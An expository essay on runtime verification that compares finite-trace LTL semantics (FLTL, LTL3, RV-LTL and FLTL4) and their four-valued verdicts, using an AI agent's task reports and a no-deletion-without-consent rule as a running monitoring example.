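# Four-valued and presumptive verdicts in runtime verification

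## What a monitor must judge, and two readings of an unfinished run

Runtime verification checks a system by watching it run. A program called a monitor reads the system's behaviour step by step and compares it with a rule fixed in advance. A monitor examines one execution and needs no model, whereas model checking, the better-known alternative, examines every execution that a model of the system allows. Leucker's *Teaching Runtime Verification* defines a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and produces a verdict. In the simplest design the verdict is true or false. But a monitor usually has to judge a run that is still going on, and for many ordinary rules neither verdict fits an unfinished run. Researchers have therefore proposed larger sets of verdicts, including four-valued sets that add "presumably true" and "presumably false" to the original two.

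Suppose an operator gives an AI agent tasks over a long session, and the agent reports each one done as it finishes. Write r for a step at which a task arrives and a for a step at which the agent reports work done. The operator has two rules. The agent must eventually report on every task, and it must never delete anything without consent. After an hour, one task is open and the agent has deleted nothing. Whether it has broken the first rule, or kept the second, depends on what one assumes happens after the last recorded step. The two standard assumptions lead to different verdicts.

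### Traces and temporal rules

A run is what the system does. A trace is the sequence of states recorded from the run, where a state is the set of propositions, or basic facts, that hold at that step. Here a state can contain r alone, a alone, both, or neither. A prefix is the part of the trace seen so far. Leucker uses "run" for the whole, possibly infinite, sequence and "execution" for the finite piece, which is all anyone observes.

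The rules come from linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about infinite traces. LTL takes the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" (∧, ∨, ¬, →) and adds operators for time:

- X φ ("next") holds at a step when φ holds at the following step. X a: the agent reports work done at the next step.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds when ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that one. ¬d U c: the agent deletes nothing until consent arrives, and consent does arrive.
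- F φ ("eventually") holds when φ holds now or at some later step. F a: a report comes sooner or later.
- G φ ("always") holds when φ holds now and at every later step. G ¬d: the agent never deletes anything.

F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ. A trace satisfies a rule when the rule holds at the trace's first step.

In this notation the operator's first rule is the response rule, G(r → F a), which says that whenever a task arrives, a report comes at that step or later. The formula doesn't number the tasks, so one report answers every task open at that moment. The second rule is G(d → c), where d means that the agent deletes something at a given step and c means that the user's consent to the deletion is on record at that step.

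### What a prefix can settle

In 1977, Leslie Lamport informally distinguished two kinds of rules. A safety rule requires that something bad never happen, and a liveness rule requires that something good eventually happen. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider later made the distinction exact. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) restates their definitions. A rule is a safety rule if every violation is exposed by some finite prefix of the run. It is a liveness rule if every finite prefix of a run has some continuation that satisfies the rule, so that no finite prefix can refute it.

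Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi defined a prefix as bad for a rule if no infinite continuation of it satisfies the rule, and good if every infinite continuation does. A prefix containing a deletion without consent is bad for G(d → c), and a prefix containing a report is good for F a. Rules like F a are called co-safety rules (some authors write "guarantee"), because every run that satisfies them has a good prefix. *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes by Bollig (2026), classifies the standard formula shapes. The table applies that classification to the agent and adds the response rule.

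| Rule | Formula | What refutes it | What confirms it | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never delete without consent | G(d → c) | a deletion without consent | nothing finite | safety |
| A report comes sooner or later | F a | nothing finite | the first report | co-safety |
| A report comes at the second step | X a | a second step without one | a second step with one | both |
| No deletion until consent, which must come | ¬d U c | a deletion before consent | consent, with no deletion before it | co-safety |
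| Reports never stop coming | G F a | nothing finite | nothing finite | neither |
| Every task gets a report | G(r → F a) | nothing finite | nothing finite | neither |

A deletion before consent immediately refutes the rule in the fourth row, ¬d U c. The rule is still not a safety rule, because an agent that waits forever for consent also violates it, and no finite prefix can show this violation. The formula combines a safety part (no deletion before consent) with a liveness part (consent eventually comes). Alpern and Schneider proved that every rule can be split this way.

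A monitor can reach a final verdict on some liveness rules. F a is one, and the first report confirms it permanently. The response rule is harder to monitor because no prefix can confirm or violate it. Amjad and colleagues call a rule a "morbidity" rule if every prefix can still be extended to a run that violates it, and the response rule has both this property and liveness.

In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart examined the LTL formulas behind a well-known collection of specification patterns drawn from a survey of real projects. Of the 97 usable formulas, 43 were of this kind and could never receive a true or false answer from any finite prefix (a later passage in the paper has 44). They call a prefix "ugly" when no finite continuation of it is good or bad. For the response rule every prefix is ugly, including the empty one, so a monitor that reports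 only definite verdicts can be switched off before the run begins.

### Three endings

A recorded trace can stop for three different reasons, and much of the later disagreement about verdicts arises because authors assume different ones.

The run may finish by itself, when the agent decides that it has no more to do and exits. If a task is still open at that point, the agent has left it undone, and nothing later can change that.

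A run can also end from outside, when the operator kills the process or a spending limit stops it. The open task is just as unfinished, but people can disagree about whether to count it against the agent.

In the third case, only the observation stops, because the log closes or the operator wants an answer now. The agent keeps working, so the open task may get its report a minute later.

In *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths*, Eisner, Fisman and colleagues worked out the difference between the first two cases for hardware. They call a finite path maximal when its last state has no successor, and truncated when it need not be maximal. A hardware reset truncates a path, and so does a simulation that runs out of test input. An engineer looking at a truncated path may want the test to run long enough to meet every outstanding obligation, or may want to excuse an obligation that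 went unmet only because the test was too short, which they describe as "the fault of the test".

The paper defines a separate semantics for each reading. When the run ends too early to settle a formula, the weak view returns true and the strong view returns false. For the response rule, each view gives the same verdict whatever the agent does. Under the weak view, F a holds on every finite path, so the response rule does too. Under the strong view, no formula of the form G φ holds on any finite path, so the response rule always fails.

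Amjad and colleagues have the third ending in mind. They treat the system's behaviour as infinite and "only our observation of the behaviour" as finite, so they consider a semantics for finite traces unsuitable. Leucker's taxonomy of monitoring lists terminated traces, finite traces that keep expanding, and prefixes of infinite traces. A working agent best fits the second category because its trace keeps growing but will almost certainly stop some day, and the monitor cannot predict when it will stop or who will stop it.

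The recorded states may be identical in all three cases. Unless the system logs its own exit as a proposition, a monitor cannot determine the kind of ending from the trace. The monitor's designer must assume it, and does so by choosing a semantics.

### The completed-trace reading

The older reading judges the rule as if the run had ended at the last recorded step, and always returns true or false. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, call this semantics FLTL and credit it to Zohar Manna and Pnueli's 1995 textbook. Amjad and colleagues dispute the credit in a footnote. They write that the textbook does not mention finite traces, and that logics of this kind appear in earlier papers Pnueli co-wrote, such as one from 1985 with Orna Lichtenstein and Lenore Zuck.

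The difficulty with finite traces lies in the operator X. At the last step there is no next step for X φ to describe. FLTL resolves this with two versions of "next". For a trace of n steps, at step i:

- Strong next, X φ, holds when i < n and φ holds at step i + 1. A next step must exist.
- Weak next, X̄ φ, holds when i = n or φ holds at step i + 1. If a next step exists, φ must hold there.

At the last step, therefore, X φ is false and X̄ φ is true for every φ. On an infinite trace the two operators coincide, because a next step always exists. The formula φ U ψ also depends only on steps within the trace, and requires ψ to hold at some step no later than n.

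"Eventually" and "always" give opposite default results at the end of a trace because they use different versions of next. F φ unfolds as φ ∨ X F φ, which says that φ holds now or that there is a next step at which F φ holds. The strong next is false at the last step, so F φ fails if φ has never held. G φ unfolds as φ ∧ X̄ G φ, using the weak next, which is true at the last step. G φ therefore succeeds if φ has held at every step.

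Eisner and colleagues call this the neutral view. Their rationale for the asymmetry is that we should demand of a finite path the most that we can reasonably expect from it. For F φ, we can fairly require a step at which φ holds, because a finite path can contain one. For G φ, we can fairly require only that φ has held at every step so far, because no finite path can prove that it will hold forever.

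Under FLTL, the verdict for the response rule is true if the trace contains a report at or after the last task, and false if a task is still open. The verdict for the consent rule is true until the first deletion without consent and false from then on.

Some laws of ordinary LTL fail under this reading. On infinite traces, X true ("there is a next step") always holds, and ¬X φ is equivalent to X ¬φ. Under FLTL, X true fails on a trace of one step. The equivalence also fails at the last step, where X φ and X ¬φ are both false, so ¬X φ is equivalent to X̄ ¬φ instead. FLTL also has no verdict for the empty trace. None of this is a defect if the run has ended. It is a defect if another state is about to arrive, because FLTL then evaluates the run as finished when the monitor just hasn't observed the next state yet.

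### The anticipatory reading

The other reading treats the prefix as the beginning of an infinite trace that nobody has seen yet. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart proposed it in 2006 under the name LTL3. Let u be the prefix and let w range over all infinite continuations, so that uw is u followed by w. The verdict on a rule φ is

- true, if uw satisfies φ for every w;
- false, if uw satisfies φ for no w;
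- inconclusive, written "?", if some continuations satisfy φ and others violate it.

LTL3 therefore assigns true to a good prefix, false to a bad prefix, and "?" to every other prefix. A true or false verdict is conclusive, meaning that no later state can overturn it, because the continuations of a longer prefix are among those already considered. Bollig proves this in a more general setting where the monitor can observe only some of the propositions.

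Bauer and colleagues defend the third value with an example from C++. A C++ program sets up its global objects before its main routine starts, in an order that the language leaves undefined. If a thread starts during that period, it may rely on a lock that does not exist yet. The rule ¬spawn U init requires that no thread start until initialisation is complete. If a thread starts first, the rule is false forever, and if initialisation comes first, the rule is true forever. Before either event, the correct verdict is "inconclusive", which a two-valued monitor cannot return. FLTL returns false in that interval because init has not happened yet, and it also returns false after a real violation, so an engineer who sees "false" cannot tell whether the program is still starting up or has already broken the rule.

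LTL3 also gives its verdict as early as possible. It returns true for the formula X true on any prefix, since every infinite continuation has a next step. This is sound only if the run never ends. If an agent may halt, its monitor cannot assume another step and so can settle fewer rules. Amjad and colleagues discuss work by Luca Aceto and others on properties that mix finite and infinite traces. In that setting, the only properties for which every trace eventually yields a firm verdict are the trivial ones, which contain either every trace or none. So LTL3 also makes an assumption about whether the run ends, the opposite of FLTL's, and some rules change meaning when runs are finite.

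LTL3 is so cautious that its verdict on the response rule is "?" after any prefix u, because u always has one continuation that violates the rule and another that satisfies it. If u is followed by a state containing only r, repeated forever, tasks keep arriving, no report ever comes, and the trace violates the rule. If u is instead followed by a state containing only a, repeated forever, the first of these reports answers every open task, no new task arrives, and the trace satisfies the rule. Bauer and colleagues and Amjad and colleagues both give this argument. It holds whatever u contains, so the verdict is the same whether the agent has promptly answered ten thousand tasks or ignored them all.

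### The late run and the regular run

Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces*, built two seven-step traces that make this complaint concrete. They tell it as the story of Alice, a verification engineer whose tools keep giving her answers she does not believe. In the agent's terms, the late run looks like this:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
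|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arrives (r) | ● | | | ● | | | |
| Agent reports (a) | | | ● | | | | |

And this is the regular run:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arrives (r) | ● | | | ● | | | ● |
| Agent reports (a) | | | ● | | | ● | |

In the late run, the first task took two steps. The second arrived at step 4 and is still open three steps later, so Alice suspects a bug. In the regular run, each finished task took two steps. The third task is open only because it arrived at the step where the trace stops, and Alice expects its report at step 9.

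Neither trace contains a deletion, so the consent rule has suffered no breach in either. The two readings judge the two rules as follows.

| Rule and reading | Late run | Regular run |
|---|---|---|
| Response rule, FLTL | false | false |
| Response rule, LTL3 | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Consent rule, FLTL | true | true |
| Consent rule, LTL3 | inconclusive | inconclusive |

The two columns are identical. FLTL returns false for both runs because each has one open task, regardless of how long the task has been open or how the agent dealt with earlier ones. LTL3 returns "?" for both by the argument above. Alice judges the late run worrying and the regular run fine because of the timing of past answers, which neither reading uses.

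FLTL returns "false" for the response rule, because a task is still open, and "true" for the consent rule, because there has been no deletion without consent. LTL3 returns "?" for both. But FLTL's verdicts can change as the run continues. A report at step 8, with no new task after it, would change the response verdict to "true" in either run, and a deletion without consent at step 8 would change the consent verdict to "false". The verdict also depends heavily on where the trace stops. After step 6, FLTL returns "true" on the response rule for the regular run and "false" for the late one, which is what Alice would want. After a new task arrives at step 7, it returns "false" for both.

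If the agent deleted something without consent at step 8, both readings would return false on the consent rule, and no later step could change that verdict. FLTL also returns false for a task that arrived a moment ago and is not yet done, so its verdict does not distinguish the two cases.

Which verdict is most useful depends on how the run ended. If the agent exited by itself after step 7, all four FLTL verdicts are right, because the agent left a task undone in each run and never deleted without consent. LTL3's "?" would be a poor answer, since it rests on continuations that will never take place. If only the log stopped, "false" is a harsh verdict for the regular run, where the agent is probably two steps from finishing its task, and "?" is accurate but of little use to the operator. If the operator killed the agent at step 7, the consent rule is still easy to judge, because the run is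 over and contains no breach. The response rule is harder to judge, because the last task of the regular run had no time to receive a report. Whether that counts as a violation is the question of fault that Eisner and colleagues raised about short tests.

### Verdicts as an ordered set

Here a verdict domain is a finite set of verdicts with a negation and an order from "less true" to "more true". Bauer and colleagues require it to be a de Morgan lattice. Any two verdicts must have a greatest verdict below both, which serves as their "and", and a least verdict above both, which serves as their "or". These two operations must distribute over each other, as they do in ordinary logic. Negation must reverse the order, and negating a verdict twice must give the original verdict.

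The two-valued domain of FLTL has false < true, and negation swaps them. The three-valued domain of LTL3 has false < ? < true, and negation swaps true and false but leaves "?" unchanged. In linearly ordered domains like these, "and" returns the lower of two verdicts and "or" returns the higher. Leucker's definition of a verdict is looser and allows a monitor to return a probability between 0 and 1, or even a value outside any such order.

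A monitor cannot always compute the verdict on a formula by applying the order to the verdicts on its parts. Before the first state arrives, LTL3 gives "?" to both F a and F ¬a. The higher of these two verdicts is "?", yet the verdict on F a ∨ F ¬a is true, because the first state must either contain a or lack it. If F d replaces F ¬a, both parts still have the verdict "?", but so does the whole formula. No rule for combining two verdicts can give both results, and Bauer and colleagues concluded that LTL3 cannot be defined by building up from the parts of a formula.

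Amjad and colleagues show that this holds only when the parts contribute nothing but their verdicts. They assign each formula two sets of traces, those that suffice to confirm it and those that suffice to refute it, and build the sets for a compound formula from the sets for its parts. A computer-checked proof shows that the result agrees with LTL3. On their account, "?" marks a prefix that belongs to neither set and so has no truth value yet, rather than a third truth value. The lattice's placement of "?" halfway between false and true is then a notational convenience and doesn't imply that the rule is half satisfied.

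On either account, if the verdict on a formula is "?", the verdict on its negation is also "?". LTL3 therefore returns "?" after every prefix for both "every task gets a report" and "some task never gets one". FLTL always gives opposite verdicts to a rule and its negation, but it can give them before the run has settled which one holds. RV-LTL, the first of the four-valued semantics, keeps the conclusive verdicts of LTL3 and uses FLTL to split "?" into two verdicts.

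## 2007 to 2010: four verdicts made from two readings

The definition of RV-LTL went through several drafts, and some of what changed between them bears on how far one can trust the result.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart first proposed the four verdicts in a two-page workshop text, *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?* (2007). They pointed out that an LTL3 monitor for a safety rule returns "?" at every step until the rule is violated. To give a more detailed answer in the meantime, they proposed splitting "?" into "possibly true" and "possibly false". They called the new logic FLTL, a name they later gave to the two-valued reading. In a longer proceedings version with the same title, they renamed it RV-LTL, for Runtime Verification Linear Temporal Logic. They changed "possibly" to "presumably" in the 2008 technical report and kept the new word in the journal article, *Comparing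 LTL Semantics for Runtime Verification* (2010). "Presumably" is the better word because any rule with the verdict "?" is both possibly true and possibly false, so "possibly" cannot distinguish the two verdicts.

The authors did not present the four verdicts as wholly new. They thought Temporal Rover, a tool that Doron Drusinsky described in 2000, already seemed to work this way, but they knew of no formal semantics for it. It is unclear which four-valued logic the tool implemented. In the workshop text, the authors mention Temporal Rover before requiring a monitor to take every continuation into account. In the 2008 report, they compare the tool to RV-LTL, which meets that requirement. Leucker, writing alone a few years later, credited the tool with the idea behind FLTL4, a simpler four-valued logic that does not meet the requirement.

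### Four cases

Let u be a prefix with at least one state. The RV-LTL verdict on a rule φ after u is

- true, if LTL3 returns true;
- false, if LTL3 returns false;
- presumably true, if LTL3 returns "?" and FLTL returns true;
- presumably false, if LTL3 returns "?" and FLTL returns false.

The four verdicts are ordered false < presumably false < presumably true < true. Negation swaps true with false and presumably true with presumably false. The verdicts form a de Morgan lattice, so they qualify as a verdict domain, but some laws of two-valued logic fail. For example, the higher of "presumably true" and its negation is "presumably true", where two-valued logic would give "true".

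RV-LTL's four values differ from those of Nuel Belnap's logic, which he devised in the 1970s for a computer that receives information from several sources. Belnap's values are true, false, "both" (the sources conflict) and "neither" (no source has supplied anything). A monitor reads a single trace, so it never receives conflicting information and has no use for "both". Negation swaps RV-LTL's two extra values but leaves Belnap's two unchanged.

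The rule (p ∨ q) U r ∨ G p, where U binds more tightly than ∨, can produce any of the four verdicts after a single state. Here p means that the agent is idle, q that it is working inside a sandbox (an isolated test environment), and r, for this example only, that a reviewer approves its plan. The rule allows the agent to stay idle or work in the sandbox until the reviewer approves its plan, or to stay idle forever.

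| The only recorded state | LTL3 | FLTL | RV-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| {p}: idle | ? | true | presumably true |
| {q}: in the sandbox, no approval yet | ? | false | presumably false |
| {r}: approved | true | true | true |
| { }: none of the three | false | false | false |

After {p}, the agent could stay idle forever and satisfy the rule, or leave the sandbox unapproved and violate it, so LTL3 returns "?". FLTL returns true because the agent has been idle at every step so far. After {q}, the agent has been active, so only an approval can satisfy the rule. FLTL returns false because no approval has come yet. Approval in the first state satisfies the "until" part at once. In the empty state, the agent is active outside the sandbox without approval, so every continuation violates the rule.

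The first two verdicts can change. If the agent goes from idle to sandbox, the verdict changes from "presumably true" to "presumably false". It stays "presumably false", even if the agent goes idle again, until an approval or a breach makes the verdict final.

*Accelerated Runtime Verification of LTL Specifications with Counting Semantics* (Medhat, Joshi and colleagues, 2014) uses RV-LTL under the name LTL4 and writes out the cases without mentioning LTL3. In this version, a rule is presumably false if FLTL returns false and some infinite continuation satisfies the rule. This condition overlaps with the one for "true". For example, every continuation of a one-state trace satisfies X true, so the rule is true, but FLTL returns false for it, so it also meets the condition for "presumably false". Readers therefore have to read the cases from the top down and take the first that applies. The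 original definition avoids the overlap by using FLTL only when LTL3 returns "?".

### The operator's two rules

The four verdicts remove one ambiguity in FLTL for the operator in the running example. RV-LTL returns "false" for a deletion without consent but only "presumably false" for an open task. This also helps the engineer with the C++ program, where start-up now gets "presumably false" and a real violation gets "false".

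The late run and the regular run fare less well. RV-LTL gives these verdicts on the response rule, step by step:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late run | presumably false | presumably false | presumably true | presumably false | presumably false | presumably false | presumably false |
| Regular run | presumably false | presumably false | presumably true | presumably false | presumably false | presumably true | presumably false |

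On the consent rule, both runs get "presumably true" throughout. On the response rule, both end on "presumably false", because each has one open task at step 7. An operator who kept the whole history of verdicts could see that the second task in the regular run got its report at step 6, but the final verdict does not show this. LTL3 never reaches a conclusive verdict on the response rule, so RV-LTL only adds "presumably" to the FLTL verdict. That qualification is accurate and useful to the operator, but the final verdict still cannot distinguish the two runs, because neither LTL3 nor FLTL can.

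The label is also too weak once the run is over. *Runtime Verification Through Forward Chaining* (2014) compares the logics on the rule "always a" and a trace where a holds at every step. FLTL returns "true", LTL3 returns "?", and RV-LTL returns "presumably true". The paper's own monitor uses FLTL, because someone who asks whether a always held in a day's transactions expects a plain yes. If the operator's agent has exited without an unauthorised deletion, "presumably true" is likewise too weak.

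### What "presumably" presumes

According to Leucker, the two middle verdicts give the two-valued verdict that would apply if the trace ended now. "Presumably false" is therefore not a forecast, though the name suggests one. As a forecast for the regular run it would be poor, because Alice expects the open task to get its report at step 9.

The course slides of Stolz and Leucker (2017) give a second reading of the middle verdicts, as what holds if the trace ends here "or goes on like this forever". For rules without a next operator, one can show that the two readings coincide. If the last state of a finite trace is repeated forever, the remaining trace looks the same at every step from the last recorded one onwards. If a has not held by then, it never will, so F a is false. If p has not failed by then, it never will, so G p is true. FLTL's verdict on the finite trace therefore equals the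 ordinary LTL verdict on the trace with its last state repeated forever.

This fits what Bauer and colleagues write in their abstract, that the system will presumably conform to the rule or violate it "once the system has stabilised" (the first version is worded slightly differently). A presumptive verdict presumes that the last state will keep repeating. In the late run the last state is empty, and if it repeats, the open task stays open. In the regular run the last state contains only a new task, and if that repeats, tasks pile up and the agent never reports. A working agent does not freeze in its last recorded state, so this presumption is a poor guide to how its run will go. Two later complaints stem from it. One is that the verdict depends too heavily on the last state. The other, raised by Morgenstern, Gesell and Schneider in 2012, is that RV-LTL can return "presumably true" at every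 step of a run that violates the rule.

### Four maxims

Bauer and colleagues defend their design with four requirements, which they call maxims. In the 2008 report these read as follows.

1. Existential next: if the verdict on X φ is true, then either the trace has a next state and φ is true there, or the trace has only one state and φ is a tautology, meaning that it holds on every infinite trace.
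2. Complementation by negation: the verdict on ¬φ is the negation of the verdict on φ, and the two verdicts differ.
3. Impartiality: the verdict is true or false only if every infinite continuation leads to that result.
4. Anticipation: if every infinite continuation leads to the same result, the verdict is that result.

The first two preserve laws that engineers know from ordinary LTL. The other two govern when a monitor may give a final verdict. The authors then check the existing logics against all four, including the weak and strong views of Eisner and colleagues. The table gives their results, along with three further properties.

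| | FLTL | Weak view | Strong view | LTL3 | RV-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential next | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Complementation by negation | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Impartiality | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Anticipation | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| φ ∨ ¬φ is always true | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Rules equivalent in LTL get equal verdicts | no | no | no | yes | no |
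| Verdict follows from verdicts on the parts | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

A one-state trace is enough to explain most of the entries. The formula X p requires p at the next step. Some continuations of the trace have p there and others don't, so an impartial logic must not return true or false. A two-valued logic has no other verdict to return, so no two-valued logic is impartial, including FLTL and both views of Eisner and colleagues.

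The weak and strong views also fail the second maxim, because the strong verdict on ¬φ is the opposite of the weak verdict on φ. After one state, the strong view rejects both X p and ¬X p, and the weak view accepts both. Both views fail anticipation even on rules that need no observation. The strong view rejects X true, although an infinite trace always has a next state, and the weak view accepts X false. The weak view also fails existential next, because it accepts X p when there is no next state.

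LTL3 fails only complementation, because an open rule and its negation both get "?". The two verdicts are complementary, since "?" is its own negation, but they are not different.

LTL3's result on complementation depends on the words "and the two verdicts differ". The 2007 proceedings version lacks them, and there LTL3 passes complementation. It fails existential next because the authors then took that maxim to require separate strong and weak next operators, and LTL3 has only one. By 2008 both results had switched, although only the wording of the tests had changed. The table is therefore best read as a statement of what the authors wanted from a monitor. It is weak evidence that the older logics were defective by some independent standard.

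Still, the maxims explain why there are four verdicts. Impartiality and anticipation together fix exactly when a monitor returns true or false, so any logic that meets both must agree with LTL3 on this. If a rule is still open, its verdict must be a third value. By complementation, the rule's negation must get a different value from the rule itself. The negation is open too, so its value can't be true or false, and there must be at least four verdicts.

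The maxims do not determine which open rules should get the upper of the two middle verdicts. A logic that swapped the two everywhere, so that a response rule with no open task was "presumably false", would still satisfy all four maxims, because existential next, impartiality and anticipation concern only "true" and "false", and complementation survives the swap. The case for taking the middle verdicts from FLTL rests instead on the authors' intuition about the response rule. In their view, if every request so far has an answer, the "always" in the rule dominates and the monitor should lean towards true, but if a request is pending, the "eventually" dominates and it should lean towards false. This intuition is reasonable, but it concerns only one kind of rule, and later authors who had other rules in mind replaced this part of the design while keeping the rest.

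### A monitor from two machines

Bauer and colleagues build their monitor as a Moore machine, a finite automaton that attaches an output to each of its states. (Their workshop text used Mealy machines, which attach outputs to transitions.) Following the definition, the monitor runs one machine for LTL3 and another for FLTL side by side and feeds each new recorded state to both. If the LTL3 machine outputs true or false, the monitor outputs the same verdict. If it outputs "?", the monitor takes the FLTL machine's output and adds "presumably". The combined machine is the product of the two, so each of its states pairs a state from one with a state from the other.

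For the response rule, the LTL3 machine needs a single state, with output "?", since no prefix ever settles the rule. The FLTL machine needs two, one for "no open task" and one for "open task". Their product has 1 × 2 = 2 states:

| Machine state | Agent reports (a) | Task arrives, no report (r without a) | Neither | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No open task | no open task | open task | no open task | presumably true |
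| Open task | no open task | open task | open task | presumably false |

A report in the same step as a task counts as an answer to it, so the first column also covers that case. The machine starts in "no open task" and produces the verdicts above for the late and regular runs.

For the consent rule, both machines have two states, "no breach" and "breach". Their product has four pairs of states, but the machines always move to "breach" together, so a run can reach only two of the pairs. A standard minimisation procedure removes the other two. Once a run enters "breach", it cannot leave. Medhat and colleagues illustrate the general point with a monitor for G a ∨ (b U c), in which the states for true and false lead only back to themselves, while those for the presumptive verdicts can lead to other states.

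FLTL has no verdict on the empty trace, so RV-LTL has none either, except when every infinite trace satisfies the rule or every one violates it. But the machine must output something before the first state arrives, and the authors chose "presumably true". The machine gives this output for both a rule and its negation, which complementation would forbid on a nonempty trace. An operator should ignore the output until the first state arrives.

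The monitors can get very large. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages*, describe where the size comes from on the LTL3 side:

1. Translate φ and ¬φ into two Büchi automata, which are finite automata that read infinite traces. Each can be exponentially larger than the formula.
2. In each automaton, mark the states from which it can still accept some infinite trace. Treat the marked states as accepting, which turns it into an ordinary automaton on finite traces.
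3. Make both automata deterministic, so that each prefix leads to exactly one state. This can cost a second exponential.
4. Form the product. The output is true if no continuation can satisfy ¬φ any more, false if no continuation can satisfy φ, and "?" otherwise.

The FLTL machine can reach doubly exponential size too. For a formula of length n, Bauer and colleagues give an upper bound of order 2^(2^n) for the combined monitor. They also cite a lower bound by Kupferman and Vardi, which shows that any such deterministic machine needs 2^(2^(cn)) states in the worst case, for some constant c > 0. So the fourth verdict doesn't raise the order of growth, and no better construction of the same kind of machine can avoid that growth. If another method seems more efficient, they argue, it covers only part of LTL, needs longer formulas for the same rules, or gives up the single precomputed machine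 and does more work while the system runs. At n = 5, 2^(2^n) exceeds four billion, but short everyday rules can stay far below that bound. The operator's two rules need two states each.

Chen and colleagues point out that an inconclusive prefix need not be ugly. After any number of steps with p alone, the rule p U q is undecided, but a q would make it true and an empty state would make it false. For the response rule, every prefix is ugly, so the operator can switch off an LTL3 monitor at once. An RV-LTL monitor has to keep running, because its verdict can still change with each new task or report. RV-LTL also returns the same verdict, "presumably false", for p U q after steps with p alone and for the response rule with an open task, so the operator cannot tell from the verdict whether a final answer is still possible.

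### Trouble on a one-state trace

Suppose the monitor has read only one state. The rules X p and X ¬p are both open, and FLTL rejects both because the trace so far has no next state. RV-LTL therefore returns "presumably false" for each. But X p ∨ X ¬p is true, because the next state must either contain p or lack it. Taking the higher of the two verdicts in the lattice gives "presumably false" instead.

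The disjunction of X p with itself also joins two rules that are presumably false, and its own verdict is presumably false. The same pair of verdicts leads to two different results, so RV-LTL is not truth-functional, meaning that one can't calculate its verdict on a compound rule from its verdicts on the parts.

Bauer and colleagues state this for both LTL3 and RV-LTL. Yet in setting up the maxims, they list rules that FLTL, the weak and strong views and LTL3 supposedly share on non-empty traces, including the rule that the verdict on φ ∨ ψ is the higher of the verdicts on φ and ψ. Their counterexample for LTL3 uses p and ¬p on the empty trace, so perhaps they thought that excluding the empty trace was enough, but X p and X ¬p give a counterexample on a non-empty trace. Taken literally, the list excludes LTL3 and RV-LTL from the class of logics to which the maxims apply. The error does little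 harm, since none of the maxims needs the rule. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024), in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, later refuted the wider claim that LTL3 has no inductive definition.

An engineer might still want to monitor the parts of a long rule separately and combine the verdicts. This is fairly safe for "and", "or" and "not" applied to rules without next operators. The combined verdict is on the correct side, true or false, but it may be only presumptive when it should already be conclusive. For example, G p ∨ ¬G p is true from the start, but the combined verdict is "presumably true" while p keeps holding.

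The other, more serious problem is that RV-LTL inherits from FLTL a distinction between ¬X p and X ¬p, which are equivalent in LTL. After one state, RV-LTL returns "presumably true" for the first and "presumably false" for the second.

Let s mean that the user withdraws consent and d that the agent deletes something, and suppose the agent must not delete anything at the step after consent is withdrawn. One engineer writes G(s → ¬X d) and another writes G(s → X ¬d). If the user withdraws consent at the last recorded step, and there was no earlier violation, the first monitor returns "presumably true" and the second "presumably false". A tool that simplifies formulas by moving negations inwards could turn the first formula into the second without anyone noticing. If the run ends there, no forbidden deletion followed, so the operator surely wants the first verdict. The second engineer could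 get it too by using the weak next, X̄ ¬d.

This dependence on wording affects only presumptive verdicts, and only for rules that contain a next operator. Conclusive verdicts come from LTL on infinite traces, where equivalent formulas always agree. Without a next operator, FLTL gives the verdict LTL would give on the trace with its last state repeated forever, so equivalent formulas agree there too. The response rule and the consent rule have no next operator, so they are unaffected. For rules about "the next step", someone has to decide what should happen when there is no next step and write that decision into the formula.

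### FLTL4: four verdicts without looking ahead

Leucker's FLTL4 has the same four verdicts (he keeps the older word "possibly") but does not use LTL3. It changes FLTL only at the last step, where X φ is presumably false instead of false and X̄ φ is presumably true instead of true. The definition is inductive, because the verdict on any other formula is computed from the verdicts on its parts. "And" takes the lower verdict, "or" takes the higher, and U and G are unfolded through their next operators.

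It also leads to a very simple monitor, which needs no precomputed automaton. For each new state, the procedure returns a pair: the verdict so far, and a rewritten rule for the next state to satisfy. Let φ be the response rule. It unfolds into (¬r ∨ a ∨ X F a) ∧ X̄ φ. Here are the first three steps of the late and regular runs, which are identical up to that point:

| Recorded state | Rule to check | Verdict | Rule for the next state |
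|---|---|---|---|
| {r} | φ | presumably false | F a ∧ φ |
| { } | F a ∧ φ | presumably false | F a ∧ φ |
| {a} | F a ∧ φ | presumably true | φ |

At the first step, ¬r and a are false and X F a is presumably false, so the bracket is presumably false. The other half, X̄ φ, is presumably true. Conjunction takes the lower of the two verdicts, so the whole formula is presumably false. The procedure then removes X and X̄, leaving F a ∧ φ, which means that a report is due and the general rule still applies. When the report comes, F a becomes true and drops out of the formula.

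Leucker suggests that working state by state like this may be more efficient in practice, though the rewritten rule will grow unless it is simplified at each step. For the response rule, the consent rule and the sandbox rule above, FLTL4 and RV-LTL return the same verdicts on every trace. Leucker's later talk *LTL semantics for Runtime Verification*, based on the journal article, uses FLTL4 in place of FLTL as the second machine in the RV-LTL monitor. This works because removing "presumably" from FLTL4's verdicts gives FLTL's verdicts.

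FLTL4 is impartial but does not anticipate. The difference appears in rules whose outcome follows from logic alone:

| Rule | Trace so far | RV-LTL | FLTL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X true | one state | true | presumably false |
| X X false | one state | false | presumably false |
| X p ∨ X ¬p | one state | true | presumably false |
| G true | any | true | presumably true |
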